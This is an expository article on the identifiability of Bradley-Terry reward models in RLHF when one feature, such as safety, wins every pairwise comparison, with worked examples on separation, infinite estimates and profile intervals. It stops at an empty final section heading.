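# Identifiability of reward models when one feature always wins in pairwise preferences

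## What does a reward model estimate, and what would it mean to recover it?

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers of language models fit it to reproduce the choices human raters made between pairs of responses, then use its scores as a substitute for human judgement. A training algorithm adjusts the language model until its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

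Most responses are better than their rivals in some respects and worse in others. A reward model that gives each response a single score therefore has to make trade-offs, such as how much helpfulness makes up for a given loss of safety. These trade-offs steer the language model when the two goals conflict. They are identifiable if the raters' choices contain enough information to determine them. Identifying them is especially hard when one feature, such as safety, decides every comparison in which the two responses differ on it, because raters then never show what it would take to outweigh that feature.

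### From choices to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a record of which one the rater chose. To get from such records to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual one as a random utility model: each response has a latent reward, and the rater's choice reflects the rewards plus noise. The standard member of this family is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, goes back to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

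$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds of a win equal the difference in scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that minimise

$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{w}) - r(x_i,y_i^{l})\big),$$

where $y_i^w$ is the response the rater chose in pair $i$ and $y_i^l$ the one the rater rejected. This is the negative log-likelihood, or cross-entropy loss. Economists will recognise a binary logit.

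*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one interpretation of the noise. Each response has a fixed utility, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater always picks the response with the higher total. The randomness comes from which rater sees the pair. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry model, while a Gaussian distribution gives Thurstone's older model. Under this interpretation, the score describes a population of raters, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that pooling them does not yield a neutral "human preference". The score depends on who the raters were and on the loss function used to combine their answers.

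There is also a shortage of comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In RLHF a given response typically meets one rival, once, so $N$ responses come with about $N/2$ comparisons, and estimating a separate score for each is hopeless. The score has to come from features that many responses share. Springall proposed a linear version in 1973:

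$$r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y),$$

with $\phi$ the list of feature values and $w$ the weights. Write $d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ for the feature difference. The probability of a win is then $\sigma(w^\top d)$, which is a logistic regression of the choice on the feature difference. It has no intercept. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of $d$ and turns a win into a loss, and an added constant would break that symmetry by favouring whichever response came first on the list.

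Real reward models resemble this case. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), developers typically use a pretrained language model as the feature extractor and put a single linear layer on top. The large difference is that the network also learns the features.

### One pair, with numbers

Take two features: safety, which is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and helpfulness on a ten-point scale. Response A is safe and scores 3 for helpfulness. Response B is unsafe and scores 6. The feature difference is $d = (1, -3)$. Suppose the weights are 2 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness. Then

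$$w^\top d = 2\cdot 1 + 0.5\cdot(-3) = 0.5, \qquad \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622,$$

and A wins about 62% of the time. The exchange rate is $2/0.5 = 4$: being safe is worth four points of helpfulness. B leads by only three, so A is the favourite, though not by much.

If the rater picks A, this pair adds $-\log 0.622 \approx 0.47$ to the loss; if the rater picks B, it adds 0.97. Choosing A moves the weights in the direction $(1-0.622)\,d \approx (0.38, -1.13)$, which raises the safety weight and lowers the helpfulness weight. However many raters judge the pair, its loss depends on the weights only through $w_{\text{safe}} - 3\,w_{\text{help}}$. A safety weight of 5 and a helpfulness weight of 1.5 also make this combination 0.5, but with an exchange rate of 3.3 instead of 4.

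### Three things "recovering the reward" could mean

If unlimited raters judged every pair in the collection, we would know each choice probability exactly. A quantity is *identified* if only one value of it is compatible with those probabilities. Fang and colleagues define this formally for scores attached to individual items, using the comparison graph, which joins two items whenever someone has compared them. The model is identifiable if any two sets of scores that produce the same probabilities on the graph must be identical. When the model includes features, the definition is also conditional on the feature differences.

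Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a looser standard, suited to reinforcement learning. They consider a dataset that contains every possible pair of behaviour segments of a given length, each infinitely often. A preference model counts as identifiable if every reward function that minimises the loss on such data has the same optimal policies as the true one. Reward functions can therefore assign quite different numbers and still meet the standard, as long as they have the same optimal policies. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough for picking the best of several responses. The exchange rate still matters under these looser standards, because getting it wrong can change the order of responses. With a rate of 3.3 instead of 4, a safe response scores lower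 than an unsafe one that is 3.5 points more helpful, when it should score higher.

Identification concerns what infinite data would reveal, not how precise the estimates from a finite sample are. If safety and helpfulness almost always vary together, a few exceptions are enough to identify both weights, but the estimates from any realistic sample may still be nearly useless.

Identification also does not guarantee a finite estimate from a given sample. Fang and colleagues give the simplest example, an item that has won all its comparisons. Raising its score always increases the likelihood, even on a graph that identifies every score, so no finite score maximizes it.

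### What the choices leave open in any case

Some things no amount of preference data will reveal, and most of them do no harm.

Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change any preference probability, because the formula uses only score differences. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt. The weight of a feature that describes only the prompt therefore cannot be recovered, and a score of 7 on one prompt cannot be compared with a 5 on another unless raters also compared responses across prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point for the linear model, where pairwise data identify only the weight directions that affect reward differences.

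Statisticians fix the remaining additive constant by convention, setting one item's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. The choice of convention doesn't affect the choice probabilities, but it does affect the reported precision of the scores. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, proved that the sum-to-zero rule minimises the total variance of the estimated scores, and showed that a poorly chosen reference item can add its own uncertainty to all the other scores. Adding invented data does not necessarily determine the constant. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) points out that adding fractional wins and losses to every match-up still leaves it free.

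Knox and colleagues describe a setting where the constant does matter. In a task that can end early, a reward of −1 per step makes it best for an agent to reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the best plan is then never to reach the goal. Preferences over segments of equal length are identical in the two cases. This problem does not arise when the reward model gives one score to a complete response, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt does not change how they compare.

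The second freedom is scale. If the noise has spread $s$, the log-odds are $w^\top d / s$, which depend only on the ratio of the weights to the noise. Weights of 2 and 0.5 with noise 1 are therefore indistinguishable from weights of 20 and 5 with noise 10. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) follows the usual practice of treating the noise scale as known, and sets it to 1 in most of its examples. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and estimates the noise separately. The exchange rate is 4 under either convention, because it is a ratio of weights and the common factor cancels.

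This holds only while the noise has the same spread for every pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that if a model learns a separate noise level for each response, pairwise choices no longer determine the scores and noise levels uniquely. Its remedy is data on how likely each response is to exceed two fixed quality thresholds. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if each pair may have its own multiplier on the score difference, any scores whose order agrees with the majority choice on every compared pair can reproduce all the probabilities exactly. The exchange rate in the worked example assumes that 62% reflects a small score difference, but it could also reflect a large one if the raters were careless on that pair.

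### When the features have moved enough

The remaining limits on recovering the weights come from which pairs the raters saw. If a feature never differs within a pair, it cancels out of every reward difference, so its weight could be anything. When two features always differ in the same proportion, the data determine only a combination of their weights, as with the single pair above.

Both are cases of one condition. Shen and colleagues observe that, because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, two weight vectors $w$ and $w'$ (with the noise scale fixed) give the same choice probabilities exactly when $(w-w')^\top d = 0$ for every feature difference $d$ in the data. If the differences span the whole feature space, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so $w = w'$. If they do not, some change in the weights leaves the choice probabilities the same for every comparison in the data.

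In the example, adding a second pair with difference $(0,1)$, two equally safe responses one point of helpfulness apart, makes the differences span both dimensions. Suppose the more helpful response wins 62.2% of the time. Then $w_{\text{help}} = 0.5$, and the first pair gives $w_{\text{safe}} = 0.5 + 3\cdot 0.5 = 2$. A thousand more pairs with difference $(1,-3)$ would not have separated the two weights. Shen and colleagues make the general point that more comparisons need not add directions, and that the likelihood contributes no direct information outside the span. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes that identifiability in the underlying model does not guarantee that the differences in a finite sample have full rank.

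When each item has its own score and no features, the corresponding requirement is that the comparison graph be connected. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of items, adding a constant to every score in one group changes nothing observable. RLHF data would fail this requirement, because responses are normally compared only with other responses to the same prompt. Shared features can make up for the missing comparisons. Li and Xu give an example with four alternatives in two unconnected groups, where raters compare $(0,0)$ with $(1,1)$, and $(0,1)$ with $(1,0)$. The first comparison determines $w_1 + w_2$ and the second determines $w_1 - w_2$. Together they give both weights, so we can also predict preferences between alternatives in different groups, which nobody compared.

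That prediction depends on the assumption that a feature has the same weight everywhere. For reward models, where nearly every response is unique, *ResponseRank* (2025) draws the cautious conclusion that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

### If the noise is not logistic

The logistic curve converts a 62.2% win probability into a score difference of 0.5, but raters may not follow that curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) drops the logistic assumption and models the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ as $\Phi(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\Phi$ is an unknown cumulative distribution function. The choice probabilities then determine score differences at most up to an increasing transformation.

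Even when $\Phi$ is unknown, comparisons can determine or bound the exchange rate if $\Phi$ is strictly increasing. If the pairs $(1,-3)$ and $(0,1)$ both have win rates of 62.2%, their score differences must be equal. So $w_{\text{safe}} - 3w_{\text{help}} = w_{\text{help}}$, and the exchange rate is 4 again. If the win rates differ, they give bounds instead. Suppose the second pair is $(0,2)$, with a win rate of 73%. The first pair's majority for the safe response shows that safety is worth more than three points of helpfulness (assuming that equal scores mean an even chance), and the second pair's larger majority shows that it is worth less than five.

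Kallus gives conditions under which rich enough data determine the scores up to one positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt, the same two freedoms as before. For three responses to the same prompt, the score difference between the first and third is the difference between the first and second plus the difference between the second and third. This holds for both the true and the fitted scores, so an increasing transformation $m$ that relates the true differences to the fitted ones must satisfy $m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v)$. The only increasing functions that do so are straight lines through the origin, whose slope is the scale factor. The argument requires all three pairings to occur and the score differences to fill a continuous range, which a reward built only from yes-or-no features would not provide. Kallus does not claim that the true scores are identifiable in general, and aims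 to recover the best policy instead.

### The feature that always wins

All of these recoveries depended on a choice probability below 1. Suppose instead that the raters always pick the safe response in pairs with differences $(1,-3)$ and $(1,0)$, but still split 62 to 38 on the pair $(0,1)$. The feature differences still span the space, but no finite safety weight gives a probability of exactly 1, so the fit keeps improving as the weight grows. The unanimous choices are evidence against low exchange rates, since a rate of 4 would again predict only 62% on the pair $(1,-3)$, but they set no upper limit. With the helpfulness weight at 0.5, a rate of 20 already predicts the safe response in 99.98% of $(1,-3)$ pairs and a rate of 4,000 predicts it in practically all of them, so a few hundred unanimous choices could not distinguish the two rates.

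Knox and colleagues prove a version of this for raters without noise. Suppose an agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that gives a reward of either −10 or some positive prize, with equal probability. A rater who never errs ranks winning above staying put and staying put above losing, whatever the size of the prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet the rankings are the same in both cases. In the Bradley-Terry model, information about the relative sizes of reward differences comes from raters occasionally choosing the lower-scoring response.

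Theorists often assume away the case where one feature always wins. Li and Xu require the true log-odds to stay below a fixed bound on every pair that raters see. Even then, a sample can be one-sided, because a large but finite safety weight may produce no reversals among the pairs collected. Li and Xu stress that a full-rank design does not prevent this. The span condition depends on which differences the raters saw, not on how they responded, so a dataset can satisfy it without containing any choice that puts an upper limit on the exchange rate.

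## What happens to the fit when one feature wins every comparison?

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means maximizing the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the loss from the previous section. On some datasets, the log-likelihood can always be increased further and never reaches a maximum. Ford (1957) identified these datasets for models that give every item its own score. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, did the same for models with weights on shared features, the case that matters for reward models.

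### Ford's condition

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state Ford's condition in terms of sports teams. All the scores have finite estimates exactly when the teams cannot be divided into two groups so that one group won every game between them. A single unbeaten team violates the condition, but it can also fail when every team has both wins and losses. For example, two strong teams might split their games with each other, two weak teams might do the same, and the strong teams might win every game against the weak ones. Adding the same amount to both strong teams' scores doesn't change the probabilities within each group, but it makes the strong teams' wins over the weak ones more probable, so the fit keeps improving as that amount grows.

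The estimates stay finite if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Moving the two groups' scores apart then makes some observed result less and less probable, so the log-likelihood eventually falls without limit. Wu and colleagues express the same condition as a graph with an arrow from $i$ to $j$ whenever $i$ has beaten $j$. A path of arrows must lead from every item to every other. When the condition fails, Butler and Whelan use the paths to sort the fitted probabilities. If paths run both ways between two items, the fitted probability that one beats the other is strictly between 0 and 1. If a path runs only from $i$ to $j$, the fitted probability that $i$ wins is 1. If there is no path either way, any probability fits equally well.

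RLHF data fail Ford's condition because responses are rarely compared with more than one other response, so the winner of almost every pair has never lost. When the reward model uses weights on shared features, the condition applies to the features rather than to individual responses.

### Separation

Write $z_i$ for the features of the chosen response in pair $i$ minus those of the rejected one. A weighting $\gamma$ agrees with the rater on that pair if $\gamma^\top z_i > 0$, is neutral if $\gamma^\top z_i = 0$, and contradicts the rater if $\gamma^\top z_i < 0$. Albert and Anderson's three categories, adapted to pairs, are then:

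- complete separation, where some weighting agrees with the rater on every pair;
- quasi-complete separation, where no weighting does that, but some weighting contradicts no choice and agrees with at least one;
- overlap, where every weighting that is not neutral throughout contradicts some choice.

Kosmidis and Firth (2020), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, summarise the result that, with a full-rank design, at least one estimated weight is infinite if and only if there is complete or quasi-complete separation. Ford's theorem is the special case in which the features only label the items. The separating weights are then 1 for every item in group A and 0 for every item in group B.

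To see why the weights diverge, start from any weights $w$ and move a distance $t$ along a separating weighting:

$$\ell(w + t\gamma) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(w^\top z_i + t\,\gamma^\top z_i\big).$$

No term of the log-likelihood falls as $t$ grows, because no $\gamma^\top z_i$ is negative, and at least one term rises. The starting point was arbitrary, so moving along $\gamma$ improves the fit from any finite set of weights. Geyer (2009), in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, proves this for a much wider class of models and calls such a $\gamma$ a direction of recession. Under overlap, any direction that changes the fit has some $\gamma^\top z_i < 0$. The corresponding term falls toward minus infinity roughly in proportion to $t$, so the log-likelihood can't keep rising.

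This failure differs from the rank problem in the previous section, where two features always differ in the same proportion and the likelihood is flat in some direction. Geyer regards a flat direction as a computational nuisance at worst, because all the maxima along it describe the same probability distribution. Along a separating direction, the likelihood keeps rising toward a limit that no finite weights reach.

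This is not specific to the logistic curve, since the argument above works for any strictly increasing curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. Kosmidis and Firth report that Silvapulle proved a parallel theorem in 1981, for models with an intercept, that covers a broad family of curves, including the Gaussian curve in Thurstone's model.

### Finding a separating direction

In a small dataset with one dominant feature, a table of wins is enough to spot separation. It is harder when the separating direction combines several features, none of which wins every comparison by itself. A linear programme, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, can find it:

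$$\text{maximise } \sum_i \varepsilon_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \gamma^\top z_i \ge \varepsilon_i, \quad 0 \le \varepsilon_i \le 1.$$

The constraints allow only weightings that contradict none of the rater's choices. The sum of two such weightings is also allowed, and it agrees with the rater on every pair where either one does. So a single $\gamma$ can agree with the rater on every pair where any allowed weighting does, and multiplying it by a large enough number raises all those margins to at least 1. The maximum is therefore the number of pairs whose fitted probability will tend to 1, and a maximum of zero means overlap.

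Geyer's procedure runs a linear programme for each observation and then one more to produce the direction. It can use exact rational arithmetic, which makes the answer as good as a proof, but it is slow. Eck and Geyer (2018), in *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families*, timed it at 4.5 seconds on a table of 128 cells, compared with 0.017 seconds for their alternative. The alternative runs an ordinary fit until the likelihood is nearly flat, then looks for directions in which the Fisher information (the curvature of the log-likelihood) is almost zero. They warn that nearly redundant features also produce near-zero curvature, so this method needs a well-conditioned design.

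Standard fitting software can report finite estimates when the true estimates are infinite. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 262 basketball games played before 3 December 2014, by which date the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. R's standard routine gave Philadelphia a score of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, and no warning. Both values should be infinite, and the reported sizes depend on where the routine stopped. Some packages check for this problem. SAS's *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* describes a rule that declares quasi-complete separation when, after at least eight iterations, some observation has a very high fitted probability and an estimated variance exceeds 5,000. According to SAS, this rule is less foolproof than its check for complete separation.

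### Eighty pairs

This example dataset is small enough to work through by hand. In 40 pairs the responses differ in safety, and the safe one wins every time. It is one point less helpful than the other response in 20 of these pairs and one point more helpful in the other 20. In another 40 pairs the responses are equally safe, and the one that is one point more helpful wins 30 times.

With $s$ for the safety weight and $h$ for the helpfulness weight,

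$$\ell(s,h) = 20\log\sigma(s-h) + 20\log\sigma(s+h) + 30\log\sigma(h) + 10\log\sigma(-h).$$

Among the equally safe pairs, the more helpful response sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so a weighting that contradicts no choice must give helpfulness zero weight. Any positive weight on safety then scores the chosen response higher in 40 pairs and scores both responses equally in the other 40. This is quasi-complete separation, and the linear programme above would return 40.

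As $s$ grows, the first two terms tend to zero and leave $30\log\sigma(h) + 10\log\sigma(-h)$. That is the log-likelihood of 30 wins in 40 attempts, and it peaks where $\sigma(h) = 0.75$, at $h = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. Its value there is

$$30\log 0.75 + 10\log 0.25 \approx -8.63 - 13.86 = -22.49.$$

Fixing the safety weight at various values and choosing the best helpfulness weight for each gives the following path.

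| Safety weight | Best helpfulness weight | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | −52.93 |
| 2 | 0.72 | −29.25 |
| 4 | 0.99 | −23.64 |
| 6 | 1.08 | −22.66 |
| 8 | 1.10 | −22.52 |
| 10 | 1.10 | −22.50 |
| → ∞ | 1.10 | −22.49 |

When the safety weight $s$ is large, the gap below the ceiling is approximately $20(3 + \tfrac13)e^{-s} \approx 66.7\,e^{-s}$. Each extra unit of weight closes about 63% of the remaining gap. The slope and the curvature shrink at the same rate, so Newton's method, which divides one by the other, adds about 1 to the safety weight at every step until it meets a stopping rule.

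The helpfulness weight also depends on where the fit stops. At a safety weight of 2, it is 0.72 instead of 1.10, because the fit still accounts for 20 wins by less helpful responses partly by lowering the helpfulness weight.

Standard errors are misleading here, as they were for Philadelphia. A fit that stops at $s = 10$ gives the safety weight a standard error of about 18. The usual Wald test, which divides an estimate by its standard error, then gives 0.55, which is no evidence that safety matters, even though safety won all 40 comparisons. Comparing likelihoods shows that safety does matter, since removing it from the model lowers the log-likelihood by about 30.

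Removing the safety feature would also distort the helpfulness weight. The more helpful response wins 50 of 80 pairs, so without the safety feature the weight drops to $\log(5/3) \approx 0.51$. Geyer complains that existing software left scientists little choice but to fit a smaller model of this kind, which doesn't fit the data or address their question.

### A lower bound and no upper bound

The true weight may be finite even though its estimate is infinite. A profile interval shows which values the data rule out. It contains every safety weight whose best achievable log-likelihood, as in the table, is within 1.92 of the maximum (half the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom). The profile rises above the cut-off of −24.41 at a safety weight of 3.44, where the helpfulness weight is 0.94, and stays above it for all larger safety weights. The 95% interval therefore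 runs from about 3.4 to infinity.

That lower end is somewhat too high. At those weights the probability of 40 safe wins in a row is still about 16%, which is hardly grounds for exclusion at the 5% level. The chi-squared cut-off assumes a likelihood with a rounded peak, and this one levels off instead. Geyer proposes a one-sided interval that avoids the approximation. He holds the remaining weights at their limiting values and finds the point at which the observed clean sweep has a probability of exactly 5%. Here that means solving

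$$\big[\sigma(s - \log 3)\,\sigma(s + \log 3)\big]^{20} = 0.05,$$

which gives $s \approx 3.04$. At that weight a safe response would win 87% of the time when it is a point less helpful and 98% of the time when it is a point more helpful.

For the exchange rate, the same profile method gives an interval from about 2.8 to infinity. The lower limit is above one even though no pair in the data sets more than one point of helpfulness against safety. A majority for the less helpful safe response shows only that safety is worth more than one point. A majority larger than the 75% in the equally safe pairs shows that it is worth more than two, by the argument from win rates in the previous section. The increase from two to about 2.8 depends on the logistic curve. A different curve would give a different lower limit, but still no upper limit.

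### What remains at infinity

Although the safety weight has no finite estimate, the choice probabilities do converge. Send $s$ to infinity with $h$ fixed, and the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ becomes

$$
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } y_1 \text{ is safer},\\
0 & \text{if } y_2 \text{ is safer},\\
\sigma(h\,d_{\text{help}}) & \text{if they are equally safe},
\end{cases}
$$

where $d_{\text{help}}$ is the difference in helpfulness. This is the limiting model. The pairs that differ in safety all have probability 1 under it, whatever the value of $h$, so they add nothing to the likelihood and carry no information about $h$. The remaining weights come only from pairs tied on the dominant feature.

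Geyer derives the general version by conditioning on the outcomes that the separating direction determines. In practice, this means deleting the pairs with $\gamma^\top z_i > 0$ and fitting the model to the rest with ordinary software. The direction $\gamma$ should satisfy this inequality for every pair where any separating direction does, as the linear programme's solution does. In the example, safety does not vary in the 40 remaining pairs, so the software drops it and returns a helpfulness weight of 1.10 with a standard error of 0.37. This standard error is valid, unlike the one for safety.

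Only half the pairs, those tied on safety, help measure helpfulness. That share can be much smaller if a classifier scores safety on a continuous scale, because exact ties are then rare. When the safer response always wins and no pair is tied, the separation is complete, the log-likelihood tends to zero, and the limiting model contains no information about helpfulness. Recording safety in a few broad grades would create ties, but it would also treat responses within a grade as equally safe, which they may not be.

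The feature that gets an infinite weight may not be the one that caused the wins. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) gives an example from sport, using a model with a home-advantage parameter. If one group of teams wins every game against another group, and all those games are at the winners' home grounds, the likelihood is highest with an infinite home advantage, even though the winners may have been better teams. In preference data, anything that accompanies safety in every pair, such as a stock refusal phrase, can get the infinite weight in the same way.

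### Infinite weights and lexicographic rules

Under a lexicographic rule, the most important feature determines the choice, and the next feature matters only when the first is tied. In the limiting model, safety works this way but helpfulness does not, because the more helpful of two equally safe responses wins only 75% of the time.

If the more helpful response instead won all 40 of the equally safe pairs, a fully lexicographic rule would fit perfectly. Eck and Geyer describe limits with this nested structure. One weighting diverges and determines every outcome on which it is not neutral. A second diverges more slowly, so that its size relative to the first tends to zero, and determines some of the remaining outcomes. Further weightings can follow the same pattern. In the altered example, the weights on safety and helpfulness would both diverge, but the weight on safety would grow faster,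 so the exchange rate between them would go to infinity.

The data do not require this, however. Let the safety weight be $2t$ and the helpfulness weight $t$. The chosen response then has a higher reward by $t$ in pairs where the safer response is less helpful, by $3t$ where it is more helpful, and by $t$ where the two are equally safe. As $t$ grows, the probabilities all tend to 1 while the exchange rate stays at 2. The same holds for any fixed exchange rate above 1.

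The same holds whenever features have finitely many levels. A weighted sum picks the safer response every time if

$$s \times (\text{smallest gap in safety}) > h \times (\text{largest gap in helpfulness}).$$

With safety at 0 or 1 and helpfulness from 1 to 10, the largest helpfulness gap is nine points. At $h = 1.10$, a safety weight above 9.9 ranks every safe response above every unsafe one. A weight of 14.5 makes the safe response win at least 99% of the time, even when the unsafe response is nine points more helpful. If two responses could differ in safety by as little as 0.001, the threshold would rise to about 9,900, and if they could differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight would be enough.

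Weights that give the same choices between responses can still train a language model differently, because reinforcement learning maximises the average score. With a safety weight of 15, one additional unsafe response per hundred lowers the average score by 0.15, and a gain of 0.14 points in average helpfulness is enough to offset it. With a weight of 1,500, the gain needed is nearly 14 points, more than the whole helpfulness scale. Both weights rank every pair of responses identically, so the raters' comparisons don't determine this trade-off. It depends on whatever selects the weight, such as a stopping rule or a penalty on large weights.

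### Accident or rule?

Raters whose true safety weight is 4 could produce 40 wins out of 40. With $h = \log 3$, the probability of this is about 30%. With ten times as many pairs, the probability that the safer response wins every comparison falls to about 7 in a million. Once an unsafe response has won a comparison in these data, the sample overlaps and the estimate is finite. This kind of separation happens by chance in sampling, and collecting more data removes it.

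Collecting more comparisons can solve the problem, but it can take many. The chance that the safer response wins every comparison falls to 5% after about 100 pairs that differ in safety if the true weight on safety is 4, about 2,000 if it is 7, and about 40,000 if it is 10.

For items with their own scores, *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a general guarantee. If $n$ items form a connected comparison graph, each compared pair meets at least $L$ times, and no item's true odds against another exceed $\kappa$ to 1, then finite estimates exist with probability at least

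$$1 - n(n-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^{L}.$$

With ten items and odds of at most 9 to 1, 72 comparisons per pair are enough to meet Ford's condition with 95% probability. The bound is conservative because it requires each item in every compared pair to beat the other at least once, which is more than Ford requires. It is also of little use for RLHF, where each pair is usually compared only once ($L = 1$). *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that Ford's condition can be checked only after the outcomes are known, and derives conditions on the true scores and the comparison graph that make it likely to hold.

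All such guarantees assume finite true scores. If raters choose the safe response with probability 1, every sample is separated. More data of the same kind raise the lower bound on the safety weight but never produce an upper bound. Geyer's lower bound grows with the logarithm of the sample size, from 3.04 with 40 unanimous pairs to 7.7 with 4,000 in the same proportions and 12.3 with 400,000.

Raters who choose the safe response every time, without error, may still be willing to trade safety for helpfulness. If they valued safety at exactly five points of helpfulness, they would produce the same 40 wins, because no pair in the example offers more than one point. They would switch to the unsafe response if it were six points more helpful, but repeating the existing comparisons would never reveal this. A finite sample in which one feature always wins is therefore consistent with a large finite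 weight with noise, a finite exchange rate without noise, or no exchange rate at all.

### What the errors contribute

If one of the 40 outcomes is changed so that a rater prefers an unsafe response that is one point more helpful, the separation disappears. The estimates become 4.18 for safety and 1.13 for helpfulness, an exchange rate of about 3.7. The profile interval for the safety weight now runs from about 2.5 to 7.1, with an upper limit that no number of agreeing outcomes could have provided.

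A dissenting preference can limit the fitted safety weight because, in the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference determines how often dissent occurs. A safety weight of 10 would give this particular dissent a probability of one in 7,000, so observing it is strong evidence against weights that large.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, reach a related conclusion about a different kind of uncertainty. They consider a person who makes yes-or-no decisions without knowing the right answer, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack incurs a loss of $c$, and failing to treat a patient who is having one incurs a loss of $1-c$. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, the expected loss is $(1-q)c$ from treating and $q(1-c)$ from not treating, so the best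 rule is to treat whenever $q \ge c$. An observer who sees the probability at which the doctor starts treating therefore learns $c$, which describes how the doctor weighs the two mistakes.

If the tests are perfect, $q$ is always 0 or 1 and every doctor makes the same decisions, so those decisions are consistent with any $c$ between 0 and 1. Laidlaw and Russell show that estimating $c$ to within $\epsilon$ takes a number of decisions proportional to $1/(p_c\,\epsilon)$, where $p_c$ measures how often cases fall near the threshold. If no cases fall near it, no number of decisions is enough.

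In their basic setting the doctor never errs, so the trade-off is inferred from close cases, not from mistakes. Preference data must also include close cases. Twenty pairs in which safety outweighs one point of helpfulness resemble perfect tests, because raters with very different exchange rates all answer alike. Pairs with helpfulness gaps near the raters' exchange rate would reveal that rate even without noise. Without such pairs, noise is the only remaining source of information about the rate, and using it requires an assumption about how errors arise.

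The single dissent shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption. If it had occurred in a pair where the safe response was also the more helpful one, so that it looked like a slip, the estimated exchange rate would be 4.5 instead of 3.7. Raters who would never trade safety for anything might still press the wrong button in 2.5% of the pairs that differ in safety. If the equally safe pairs still split 75 to 25, unlimited data from these raters would give a fitted exchange rate of about 4.1. Halving the rate of slips would raise it to 4.6, so the fitted rate, though finite and precise, reflects how often these raters make mistakes.

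An analyst could detect the mistake with enough dissents. The fitted model predicts about seven times as many dissents when the safe response is less helpful as when it is more helpful, whereas slips are equally common in both cases. A handful of dissents is too few to tell the two kinds of error apart.

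## Does the problem disappear in a large neural reward model?

In the eighty-pair example, which had only two weights, ten dissenting choices kept the helpfulness weight finite, and only the safety weight diverged. A reward model built on a language model has billions of weights, usually far more than the number of preference pairs. It can often fit the dissents too, and then the loss has no finite minimum in any part of the model. Because the problem then affects every feature, an analyst can no longer find the dominant one by looking for the weight that diverges.

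### Why a network can separate its training data

Suppose the network is frozen and only a final linear layer is trainable. Llama 3.1 8B represents each response with 4,096 numbers, so the feature difference $z_i$ of each pair also has 4,096 entries. If the differences of $n$ pairs are linearly independent, which is possible for $n$ up to 4,096, the equations $\gamma^\top z_i = 1$ have a solution that separates the data completely, whichever responses the raters chose. Training the whole network changes the features too, so it can separate much larger datasets.

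This works because most pairs have only one label. If ten raters judge the same pair and split six to four, no reward model can fit all ten labels, because it gives the pair a single score difference. The loss on that pair is lowest at a difference of $\log(6/4) \approx 0.41$. With one label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, even if raters in general are almost indifferent between the two responses.

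In the two-weight model, separation was evidence that some feature or combination of features had won every comparison. A neural network may separate the data only because it is flexible enough to fit every comparison.

Theoretical guarantees for neural reward models have to work around this problem. Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network predicts preference probabilities accurately, but they measure its error with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence capped at a constant, because the uncapped divergence can be infinite. Models can satisfy such a guarantee even if their scores on near-certain pairs differ greatly.

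### Gradient descent without a minimum

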